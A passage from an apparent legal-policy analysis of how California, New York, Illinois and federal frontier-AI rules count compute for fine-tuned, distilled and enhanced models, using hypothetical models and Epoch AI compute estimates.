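In July 2025, the bill did not yet include the condition about the person's own computing. The amendments attached to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covered anyone with annual revenue above $100 million who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and later modifications. A company above the revenue threshold could easily have met that definition by fine-tuning another company's model, while a startup below it could not.

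In September the legislature split the duties into two tiers and opened the lower one to companies of any size. Without another limit, every small company that fine-tuned a base model above 10^26 operations might have become a frontier developer. The own-compute condition in the September text prevents this. That would explain why the condition became necessary then, though none of the published analyses gives this reason.

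The committee's September analysis describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". This supports the own-compute reading because it refers to the company's own resources, although a company can have access to compute without using it. The bill's sponsors, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, wrote that the bill covered companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training and would impose "no burden on smaller companies". This also fits the own-compute reading, but parts of the letter describe the July version of the bill. The news report *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* also describes the July version, and says the bill was designed not to burden startups and researchers who fine-tune leading developers' models.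 If that was already the aim in July, the September condition made it much more explicit.

Commentators disagree, and few of them compare the two definitions. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the final votes, argues that only a company's own compute counts and concludes that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied by quoting the counting sentence and asking why the original training run wouldn't be included. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must include the base model's pretraining, and answers that the statute "seems to say yes". His answer is right for the model's total compute, but it doesn't establish who the developer is, because he relies on the definition of a frontier model and does not discuss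 the condition about what the person has used.

Law-firm and trade summaries can mislead because they shorten the definition. A National Law Review summary describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and omits the rest of the definition. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts later training "applied to the model" without specifying who does the training. Someone who read only these summaries would probably conclude that Company 2 is covered in all three cases below.

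### Models B, C and D

| Model | Total operations | Company 2's own operations | Frontier developer if only own compute counts | Frontier developer if compute is inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.1×10^26 | 4×10^25 | Nobody | Company 2 |
| C | 2.01×10^26 | 10^24 | Company 1, for the base | Company 1 for the base, Company 2 for C |
| D | 2.4×10^26 | 4×10^25 | Company 1, for the base | Company 1 for the base, Company 2 for D |

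If only a company's own operations count, model B is a frontier model with no frontier developer. Company 1's base model is below the threshold, and Company 2 didn't use enough computing to reach it alone. If Company 1 had done the same reinforcement learning itself, the result would be model A, and Company 1 would be its frontier developer.

The state could still learn of an incident involving B, because members of the public may report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Company 2 could presumably do so voluntarily. But the office must review reports from frontier developers, while reviewing reports from the public is optional.

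For model D, the own-compute reading makes SB 53 narrower than SB 1047. Company 2's 4×10^25 operations would have made it the developer of a new covered model under the vetoed bill, but under SB 53 it has no duties. It would still have none if it added 9.9×10^25 operations to the 2×10^26 base, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour and bring the model's total to nearly three times the threshold. Company 2 would become a frontier developer only if its own training of the model passed 10^26 operations, which could happen over several rounds. Two more rounds of 4×10^25 operations each would bring its own total to 1.2×10^26, and it would cross the threshold halfway through the last one.

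The inherited-compute reading has the opposite problem, most clearly for model C. Company 2 would become a frontier developer by adding 0.5 percent to the base model's compute, and so would a student who added far less. The student might not have to publish a transparency report, because such a small change is hardly a substantial modification, but the duty to report critical safety incidents has no such exception. Company 2 would also need to know the base model's total compute, and Curl points out that Alibaba never disclosed how much it used to train Qwen, a widely used family of open-weight models.

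Even if a developer inherits the operations used to train the base model, the total is unclear when several companies have modified the model in turn. Suppose Company 1 trains a base model with 7×10^25 operations, then Company 2 and Company 3 each add 2×10^25, for a total of 1.1×10^26. The counting sentence mentions only the original run and what "the developer" applies, so Company 3 could argue that its total is 9×10^25, which leaves out Company 2's work. The counterargument is that the sentence lists what the total "shall include" without excluding anything else, and the main definition simply refers to the computing power used to train the model.

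Companies that cooperate are in a different position from the strangers in model B. If two companies jointly carry out a single run of 1.2×10^26 operations and each pays for half, it seems natural to count the full run for both. If a company hires a contractor to do its reinforcement learning, the contractor's operations should count as the company's own. Sister companies are a harder case because the law combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't mention affiliates when it measures computing. A corporate group could have one subsidiary do model A's pretraining and another its reinforcement learning, then argue that neither had used 10^26 operations. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's instruction to look past such structures, but courts must interpret SB 53 liberally and would probably not accept such a transparent arrangement.

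### The $500 million tier

SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A frontier developer with $80 million in revenue is therefore large if its parent company has $2 billion in revenue. An investor's revenue does not count merely because the investor holds a minority stake without control.

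The revenue does not have to come from AI. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a new laboratory could raise billions, train a model with 10^27 operations and remain in the lower tier until it had enough sales. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 would become large on 1 January 2027, because the law has no transition period.

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
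|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | Yes | |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Publish, follow and annually review a safety framework | | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about following the framework | | Yes |
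| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | | Yes |

Only a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty. A smaller one has to publish its report and disclose incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't. Under the whistleblower rules, however, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees.

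At the committee's hearing on 11 September, the vice chair, Diane Dixon, worried that dangerous developers with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that smaller entities would "all have some level of obligation", according to the transcript published by CalMatters. This is correct for a small company that trains a frontier model from scratch, but not for one that builds on another company's model, if only its own computing counts. High revenue wouldn't bring such a company under the law either, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so Company 2 in model D could earn $50 billion a year and still have no duties.

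### After the weights are released

Company 1, which trained the base of models C and D, is a frontier developer under any reading of SB 53. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "modification" or "copying", so Company 1 must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights.

If Company 1 is large, its framework has to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including foreseeable risks from deploying its models. Since deployment includes handing a model over for modification, a framework that ignored what others might do with the weights would be hard to defend. But SB 53 doesn't specifically require tests of modified versions, as SB 1047 would have done, or forbid a release that is too risky. The cybersecurity part of the framework covers only "unreleased" weights. The enacted law also omits an earlier draft's requirement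 that large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, quoted in the committee's September analysis, asked for a clause stating that a developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". Out of Control warned that Company 1 might have to update its transparency report whenever a stranger altered its model, even if it could not identify the stranger. The legislature passed the bill without adding such a clause, and LegiScan shows no amendments after 5 September.

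For transparency reports, the omission probably doesn't matter. The duty falls on the frontier developer that deploys a modified version, and Company 1 doesn't deploy Company 2's version unless it offers that version to others, for example through its own cloud service.

The duty to report incidents is less clear. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Suppose someone removes the safeguards from Company 1's base model and uses the altered copy in an automated cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The copy may no longer be one of Company 1's models, but the incident could still pertain to the original if releasing it created a foreseeable risk of such an attack and materially contributed to it. Company 1 would be wise to report the incident once it found out. Reporting is a small burden, and the law does not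 require developers to monitor what happens to released weights.

Beyond any reporting duties, SB 53 does not make Company 1 liable for the damage. Ordinary negligence law still applies because the act leaves duties under other laws in place.

### Whether the narrow scope is justified

The most common argument for the narrow scope is that it protects small companies. The legislature mentions avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier" in its findings, and Anthropic argues in its letter supporting the bill that such companies are less likely to develop powerful models. The narrow scope also benefits researchers. If compute were inherited, a university that spent $10,000 fine-tuning a large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. If the university had more than $500 million in revenue, it might count as a large frontier developer, which would have to publish a framework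 for managing catastrophic risk.

Ordinary businesses would have the same problem. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the original model's training compute was above the threshold, counting that compute might make Airbnb a frontier developer, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Wiener told the September hearing that it was "really important for innovation" for laboratories to release models that others could use, and fewer companies would use them if downloading one might bring legal duties.

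A rule that counts only a company's own compute is also far easier to apply, because the company needs to know only about its own operations, as it would have under the Commerce Department's draft regulation.

The main objection is that danger depends on the model and not on how many companies trained it. Models A and B have had the same training, and transferring the weights to another company doesn't make B safer. Curl warns that companies such as Cursor, which makes coding software, could fine-tune open weights and offer models near the frontier with little oversight. *Out of Control* predicts that large companies will routinely customise other developers' models, and that California will then try to regulate them too. Even the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier"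 as new firms enter the market.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition criticized the revenue test on similar grounds. It cited DeepSeek as a small company with a highly capable model, and quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. That criticism is fair, but the own-compute condition matters more for modified models because it removes a company from the law altogether, while the revenue test only moves a company to a lighter set of duties.

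It also protects more companies than the argument about small firms justifies. The revenue tier already spares small developers the most expensive requirements. Exempting model C's second company makes sense because it changed the base very little. But the second companies in B and D each spent about $56 million on computing at $2 an hour. Few academics or small startups could spend that much, and a company that can also can afford to publish a model's release date and intended uses.

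## Other American rules that treated derivatives differently

New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition of a frontier model as California, but New York's legislature first passed a different one that also covered some models distilled from larger ones. At the federal level, a 2025 export rule required a company that further trained an openly released model beyond a set amount to get a licence before sending the result abroad. A 2026 executive order replaced the compute threshold with a classified test of hacking ability.

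### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defines a frontier model in two ways. The first resembles SB 1047's main test and covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covers a model produced "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 had a rule like the second.

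The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique (training on examples of the desired output) that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Model E fits most of this definition if it has fewer parameters than its teacher. But the act set no measure of similarity, and a student with a fortieth of its teacher's training compute may match it on some tasks and do far worse on others. A developer that distilled only the teacher's programming skill could have argued that the models weren't similar enough. The definition would also have excluded a student as large as its teacher, and probably one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader.

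E is close to the $5 million floor. On the earlier assumptions about an H100 chip, 5×10^24 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours, which cost $7 million at $2 an hour but only $3.5 million at $1. E passes the floor if the price is above $1.42 an hour. At that same price, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so falling prices would have weakened both parts of the definition at the same rate.

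The act's duties also depended on who trained E, because they fell only on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If the teacher's developer also trained E, it would have spent about $288 million on the two models at $2 an hour. Before deploying E, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, record its tests in detail and put safeguards in place, and it could not have deployed E if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a separate company trained E, it would have spent $7 million and had no duties. That company would have become a large developer only when it trained its fifteenth such student.

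So the clause would have stopped large developers from treating their own small models as exempt, but it would not have covered a startup that copied the abilities of someone else's model. It also applied to only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to meet the first definition's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A model distilled from E would not have counted, however capable it was.

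The act had no similar clause for fine-tuning, and its definition of compute cost made it uncertain whether even model A reached the cost floor. The definition counted only the compute "used in the final training run". If model A's reinforcement learning counted as a separate run, the final run cost $56 million at $2 an hour, and A was below the floor. More likely, the phrase was meant to cover all the training that produced the finished model and exclude experiments and failed attempts, which is how Epoch AI uses it. Both stages would then count, and together they cost $154 million. On either reading, Company 2 would have had no duties for models B and D, because it spent only $56 million itself.

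### New York adopts California's wording

Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments followed in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2027.

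The amendments removed the $100 million floor and the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new definition keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later training toward it, in wording that Cooley describes as lifted nearly verbatim from California's law.

The quoted passage doesn't mention distillation. Hochul's complaint about specificity would fit the distillation clause, because the act said little about what counted as similar capabilities, but lawmakers may have dropped the clause just because California had no equivalent. They could have kept it and defined similarity more precisely, for example by a score on named benchmarks.

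New York's amended law no longer covers model E, whoever trained it and whatever it can do, because its total of 5×10^24 operations is too low. In other respects the new definition is broader. At $1 an hour, model A's computing would cost $77 million, too little for the original act to cover it, but the amended act covers it based solely on its total of 1.1×10^26 operations. The meaning of "final training run" also no longer matters.

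The amendments also changed which developers count as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they replaced the test based on compute spending with one of $500 million in annual revenue. A new laboratory that spent $281 million training the base of models C and D would have been a large developer under the original act before it sold anything, but under the amended act it has only the lighter duties until its revenue meets the new test.

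The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies only two differences in scope between the laws. The RAISE Act requires a connection to New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. An accredited university that fine-tuned a large open-weight model for academic research therefore could not become a frontier developer under the New York law, even on the inherited-compute reading.

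New York may also be able to clarify sooner than California whose operations count. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, while California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature.

### Illinois and the sentences it dropped

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on the same day as New York's amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions closely match those of the other two states. The counting sentence in the version that the Senate sent to the House, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has almost the same wording as California's. Under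 that text, models A, E and F have the same status as under SB 53.

The result for Model B is less certain because the Illinois Senate's text and California's law define a frontier developer in different words. California's law requires that "the person has used" enough computing power, or intends to. The Illinois text covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. As in California, B has no frontier developer on the own-compute reading, while Company 2 is its developer on the inherited-compute reading.

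The own-compute reading is still somewhat better, because the phrase would otherwise be redundant. But the Illinois text lacks the words that most clearly support this reading in California, and a cautious lawyer would take that into account when advising Company 2.

An earlier Illinois Senate amendment addressed modified models directly in two sentences. Under the first, the original trainer of a frontier model was not a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". Under the second, the unaffiliated person was a frontier developer if they met the definition with respect to the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 21 May, proposed deleting both sentences but gave no reason. The Senate's final text omits them.

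For models C and D, the first sentence would have given Company 1 roughly the protection that the California Chamber of Commerce had unsuccessfully requested. But it was badly drafted. Read literally, it might have meant that Company 1 stopped being a frontier developer, even for its own base model, as soon as someone else modified a copy. The second sentence would not have settled Company 2's position, because whether Company 2 "meets the requirements" depends on the same ambiguous phrase. Neither sentence would have helped with model B, whose base was never a frontier model. A court may now be unsure whether the senators rejected the idea or merely thought the sentences unnecessary.

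Illinois adds a check on updates to existing models. Its act is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In the Senate's text, the audits cover the whole section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and a framework must explain when the developer considers a model modified enough to need a new report. An auditor could therefore notice a developer ignoring its own standard, though the developer still chooses that standard, as in California.

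How the rules treat companies that modify other people's models will matter more as more base models pass the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The 2025 export rule

The most detailed federal provision on further training was in an export control. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model", but not the collection and curation of training data. The rule made exceptions for many companies based in the United States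 and 18 other places, and the Bureau would have refused most other applications by default.

BIS exempted published weights, explaining that no open-weight model was then known to exceed 10^26 operations and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them.

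These exemptions did not settle what should happen when a company downloads an open model, trains it further and keeps the result private. BIS recognised that users might need to fine-tune open models for beneficial purposes, so it kept the modified weights exempt if the additional training stayed within a limit. According to the rule's preamble, the limit was 2×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, "whichever is higher".

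Two law firm papers, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, give a different fixed number, 2.5×10^25, which is 25 percent of the rule's main threshold. For the rule's percentage test, Perkins Coie uses the model's total training operations, while ArentFox Schiff uses those of the most advanced open-weight model, a reading closer to the preamble.

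The discrepancy in the fixed number doesn't affect the test models. The table uses the preamble's figures and rests on three assumptions: Company 2 keeps its weights private, its base model is the most advanced open model of its time, and the operations "needed" to match that base model are the ones the base model's developer used.

| Model | Reference amount | Further training allowed | Further training by Company 2 | Result |
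|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7×10^25 | 2×10^25 | 4×10^25 | Export control applies |
| C | 2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 10^24 | Exempt |
| D | 2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 4×10^25 | Exempt |

SB 1047 would have done the opposite, making Company 2 responsible for D but not for B. The export rule added the base model's operations to those of the company that modified it, so B's total was 1.1×10^26 even though neither company had reached 10^26 alone. BIS would hardly have needed to exempt modest amounts of further training if the base model's operations hadn't counted. D was exempt, despite having more than twice B's total, because it built on a model that foreign governments could already download. This fits the purpose of an export control, which is to deny other countries something they don't have.

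The allowance also rose with the best open model. If somebody had published the 2×10^26 base of C and D before Company 2 finished model B, B would also have been exempt, because its total would have been below the reference amount. A company would have had to follow other developers' releases to know whether its own model needed a licence.

BIS also tried to stop developers from escaping the rule by modifying a model later. A controlled foreign-made model remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory), even if the developer used uncontrolled chips for that work. Company 2 would have needed permission to send model B's weights to a customer in a country without an exception, but it could have escaped the control by publishing them.

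Because the rule was an export control, it did not require Company 2 to test model B or report anything about it within the United States. Models E and F were too small for the rule to cover, and using E's teacher model to generate E's training data would probably have fallen under the exclusion for data collection.

Companies never had to comply with these controls. The rule set a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule, and AGORA now marks it as defunct. The Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links it to a planned regulation titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

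### A secret capability test

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. It instead directs several departments to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

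With a test like this, it doesn't matter how a model acquired its abilities. If model E learned from its teacher how to find and exploit software flaws, it could qualify as easily as a model with forty times its training compute. So could a version of model C that Company 2 had trained on examples of successful attacks, even if the base model did not qualify. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it was trained with 10^27 operations.

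Model F could qualify too, but only if the testers let it use its tools and reason at length. With a short time limit and no tools, F would do little better than when its training ended. The order leaves the test conditions to the classified process, so the public cannot know whether they match what a determined attacker would use.

Secrecy is also a problem for developers. Company 1 can work out in advance when model A will pass 10^26 operations, but it cannot calculate the model's score on a test it hasn't seen. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and by allowing agencies to share assessments "as appropriate". Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published test. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike, or whether it tests modified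 versions at all.

The test is also limited to hacking, so E would not qualify if it could help someone make a biological weapon but not help them hack. Executive Order 14110's capability definition covered both dangers, although its compute threshold would have excluded E anyway.

The order's biggest weakness is that participation is voluntary. Developers can offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. E's developer could decline, and the government would then have trouble testing the model unless it was publicly available. The access period also comes before a model's release, whereas other people modify an open-weight model after release. The order has no provision for modified versions, so Company 2 would have to offer model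 C or D separately.

The departments had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the framework. According to the trade-press report *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026), the White House briefed industry leaders on the finished framework on 4 August, and the framework excludes open-weight models. If that is right, it does not cover the base of models C and D, however good that base is at hacking. It might still cover a private model that Company 2 built on that base.

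Park objects that closed developers face delays and costs that their open-weight competitors avoid. This is less persuasive for a voluntary scheme, because a closed developer can avoid the delay by not taking part. Excluding open-weight models matters more for safety, because anyone can train them further and they cannot be recalled.

### The bills in Congress

Two proposals from Representative Jay Obernolte would create federal duties for developers of frontier models. The first is *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's frontier provisions closely follow the state laws, with some changes, including a revenue threshold for "frontier developers".

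California has a revenue threshold only for large frontier developers. Extending it to every frontier developer would protect students and startups that fine-tune large models, even if inherited compute counted. But it would also exempt a new company with little revenue that trained a model from scratch using more than 10^26 operations.

Obernolte's second proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's, except that the counting sentence ends with "other substantial modification" where California's has "material". Unlike California's law, the bill defines its term, as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature.

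This definition works well for deciding when a developer must report on a model again, because it can include new tools and other improvements that add no training operations. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set the criteria, whereas California lets developers choose their own. As in California, improving model F in this way would not require a report.

The definition makes little sense in the counting sentence, however. Releasing a model's weights takes no training compute, so there is nothing to count. Some training that should count also falls outside the definition. Suppose a developer adds 4×10^25 operations of continued pretraining on broad data to a 7×10^25 base. In California, the added training is a material modification if it isn't fine-tuning. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is not a change in deployment, and the base is not yet a frontier model. The total should still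 be 1.1×10^26, because the main definition covers all the computing power used in training, but the drafting gives the developer an argument for leaving out the second stage.

Like the Illinois text, the bill is unclear about model B. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications", but does not state whether the entity must have used all of that computing power itself.

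The largest duties depend on a developer's size. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years, together with its affiliates, and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Spending on fine-tuning and modification counts, so a frontier developer that mainly customises other developers' models could become large that way. Company 2's $56 million for model D would by itself fall far short of the $1 billion. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and developers in it face assessments by licensed outside organisations.

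Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill nevertheless directs officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Officials could not bring models E and F under the law, even if they concluded that such models posed catastrophic risks.

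Neither proposal is in force. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act still has blanks for its bill number and committee.

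## How much later training and other enhancements add below 10^26

Most of the rules so far would leave out models E and F, and several would miss B. How much this matters depends on what models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can do. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which probably fall below that number, trailed the best closed ones by only a few months on general benchmarks. In coding, the software company Cursor closed most of the remaining gap, at least on its own tests, by further training a model another developer had built. Evidence on dangerous abilities is more limited and comes mostly from hacking tests.

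### Which models exceed 10^26

The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch estimates Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26. The only other model on the list with an estimate above the threshold is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26. Epoch labels that figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. Epoch gives no number for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

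These estimates are rough because many developers don't publish parameter counts or token totals, so Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25, so an average error could mean the true total is above 10^26. Epoch didn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute. An outside regulator checking a developer's total would have the same problem.

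According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations, though there may well be larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5×10^27 operations.

Crowell & Moring's figure of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 matches the median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch's projections for 2027 range from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts new training runs, not versions. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch treats the two as one model. A copy like model C would not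 appear in Epoch's projection, even though its cumulative compute also exceeds 10^26 operations.

### The best open-weight models

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and some publish enough detail to estimate their models' training compute. According to Tramel, who tracks training data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.0×10^24 operations, 3 percent of the American threshold. For GLM-5, released in early 2026, Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8×10^24 operations. If its successor, GLM-5.2, started from the same pretraining, later training would have to use almost fourteen times the pretraining compute to bring the total to 10^26.

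It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, falls below the threshold. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If it uses the same fraction of them per token as Kimi K2 and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen 3 models were, its pretraining took about 2×10^25 operations. Either assumption could be badly wrong, but pretraining alone would reach the threshold only if together they made this estimate at least five times too low.

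These models score much better than their compute would suggest. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

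On the estimates above, Grok 4 used about 70 times as much compute as GLM-5's pretraining. That is more than two and a half years of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The lag in ability is far shorter, partly because training methods improve and partly because compute predicts ability only loosely. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI was behind on training methods.

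However, the lag has, if anything, grown slightly since Epoch AI measured it at three months and 7 points.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Enhancements are hard to compare because they improve different things. Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. For example, if a model trained with 2×10^25 operations answers questions as well with web search as a model trained with 10^26 does without it, the compute-equivalent gain of web search is five.

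"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews published results on tool use, prompting, software that organises a model's work, choosing among several answers, and better training data. It reports no new experiments. Most of the enhancements improved benchmark performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where an enhancement required it, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A fivefold gain would let model F, trained with 5×10^25 operations, do a particular task as well as an unenhanced model trained with 2.5×10^26.

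That holds only for the task on which someone measured the gain. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation. One also can't multiply the gains of several enhancements together, because two of them may fix the same mistakes. The gain does mean that F can reach a level of ability that legislators may have associated with models above the threshold. It doesn't mean that F catches up with its larger competitors, because the developer of a 2.5×10^26 model can add the same tools.

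*Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models* (2025) later applied the measure to models trained to reason at length and found that, at least on some benchmarks, they were as big an improvement as the transformer. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if developers get their gains from reasoning while pretraining stalls, a legal threshold based on pretraining no longer tracks capability, and many more companies may be able to build frontier models.

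### Reinforcement learning takes a larger share

The share of compute going to later training has risen steeply in the cases with published figures. Erben and colleagues put it at about 1 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor then disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor is unusual because it didn't pay for the pretraining and could spend its whole budget on later training. A company that pretrains its own models may divide its compute quite differently.

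The returns on this compute are disputed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning uses training compute very inefficiently. One reason is that the model gets far less feedback than in pretraining, where it is corrected on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning for coding, an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which step was the mistake.

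Cursor's own results give the argument some support. Composer 1.5 had the same pretrained base as Composer 1 and twenty times as much reinforcement learning. Its score on Cursor's benchmark of real programming tasks rose from 38.0 to 44.2, a real improvement but a small one for that much more training.

Epoch AI replied to a related analysis that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Gains also look larger in the broader trend than in the Composer comparison. Since those models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the faster rise, because reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question.

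### Cursor's Composer models

Composer 2, from March 2026, is close to a real example of model B. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company tested several open-weight bases for a coding model to use in its programming software and chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained the base further on a large body of data, mostly code. It then had the model attempt programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's software and rewarded good solutions.

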